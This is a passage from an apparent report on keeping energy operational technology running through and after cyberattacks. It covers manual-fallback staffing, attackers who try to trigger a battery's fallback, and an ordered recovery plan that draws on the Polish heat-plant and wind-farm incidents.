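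SANS asked 696 industrial security professionals for their opinions, and nobody tested their plants. Some respondents may have been too pessimistic, but executives seem more likely to be too optimistic. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue, though Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that their engineers are less sure. A 2023 SANS Institute survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running. Manual capacity has not necessarily collapsed since then, because a site can have a good plan and still be unable to follow it for more than a day.

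When an operator cannot trust its remote data or communications, the number of field engineers often limits how many substations it can staff. Suppose an operator has 30 normally unstaffed substations and 20 engineers working 12-hour shifts. Only ten engineers are on duty at any time, so with one at each site, 20 substations have nobody. The operator should decide which ten substations matter most, and borrow staff from neighbouring companies before its own are exhausted.

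Recovery can take longer than two days. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), an earlier SANS survey of 330 people, reports that 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix and 3% took over a year. A plant may not need to run by hand for all of that time, but a fallback that works for 48 hours won't cover every case. An automatic fallback such as the battery's fixed schedule can run for months, so the operator should save its staff for equipment that has no automatic fallback.

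### Attackers who want the fallback

An intruder who can't control the battery may still be able to send bad commands until it falls back to its fixed schedule. If that schedule earns €6,000 a day less than the dispatch model, triggering it every day costs the operator about €2.2 million a year. The fallback is still safer than letting the intruder control the battery, because a command to charge at full power at the wrong moment could overload a line. The more a fallback costs, the stronger the evidence the operator should require before starting it. One failed comparison is enough to change the forecast, but stopping a generator should require a second, independent sign of trouble.

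The risk is greater when many sites share the same fallback. If 60 batteries of 50 MW each stopped discharging the moment a common link failed, the grid would lose 3 GW, which would use up its entire margin for a sudden loss. If they instead reduced power over ten minutes, as in the decision table, the grid would lose 300 MW a minute, and other generators would have time to start. Grid companies need to know what the batteries in their region will do when a link fails, because no single owner can see the total.

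The fallback may also be easier to attack than normal operation. Wind farm substations often use mobile routers as a backup link. In Poland, intruders used such a router to get from a wind farm to the smaller heat plant, through a private mobile network that connected different companies' devices. The operator should protect its backup links as well as its main ones. If the control room gives orders by telephone during a fallback, the person at the substation should call back on a known number before acting.

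### Staff who forget how

Crews also get worse at manual operation if they don't practise it. CISA and its partners say that involving people in decisions keeps up the training they need in an emergency, but an engineer who approves a model's plan every morning isn't practising how to make one. The operator could have each of its five crews work one shift a month with the dispatch model switched off. At €2,000 per eight-hour shift, this would cost €120,000 a year. If that is too expensive, one shift per crew each quarter would cost €40,000 a year, and the crews could practise on a simulator in between.

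Field staff need practice as well. In the survey that Christopher describes, organisations that included front-line technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report being well prepared. This link may exist because well-prepared organisations do more of everything, but technicians are also the most likely to notice that a manual valve has rusted shut. Only a third of respondents tested or simulated recovery of their OT systems, although 66% had backups or other recovery procedures.

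### Trusting the machines again

Recovery has to follow a certain order, because each repair relies on earlier ones.

1. **Remove the intruder.** At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff began repairs at about 7:30, but the intruders remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have undone the work. The operator should disconnect remote links first, including mobile ones and those that belong to suppliers.

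2. **Save the evidence.** The plant's staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. CERT Polska says this shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. In midwinter that was probably the right choice. A plant that keeps spare controllers can install one and set the damaged one aside for investigators, and copying logs to a separate server every few minutes saves most of them in any case.

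3. **Install clean firmware and control programs.** Some of the RTUs on the Polish farms could check firmware signatures, but nobody had switched the check on, and a flaw would have let an intruder bypass it. The operator should get firmware directly from the maker, verify it on a separate computer and install the version that fixes the flaw. Backups also need checking. Intruders had reached the smaller plant's network by 18 December, 11 days before the attack, and suspicious activity at the larger one began in March. A backup made during that time may contain their changes.

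4. **Replace keys and passwords.** This has to come after the firmware, or malicious firmware could steal the new keys. It should include sites that seem unharmed, because CERT Polska notes that energy companies commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites.

5. **Restore the model.** The operator needs a version from before the intrusion that also passes its tests on frozen reference data. It should keep readings from the attack out of future training, and mark those from the fallback period, when the battery was following a fixed schedule. A model trained on them without that label could learn the schedule as normal behaviour.

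6. **Reconnect in stages.** The invented operator could begin by receiving readings from one site and comparing them with a portable meter. The dispatch model would then run without controlling anything, before taking control of the battery with a limit of 5 MW for a day, 25 MW for a week and finally 50 MW. If a sign from the decision table reappears, the operator goes back one stage. Links through other companies' networks should come last. CERT Polska advises giving a private mobile network no more trust than the internet if its users can't check how it is set up.

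Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems after the 2022 attack. An operator that would need new hardware at every site after a similar attack should find out now how many spares its supplier keeps and how many other customers would need them at the same time.
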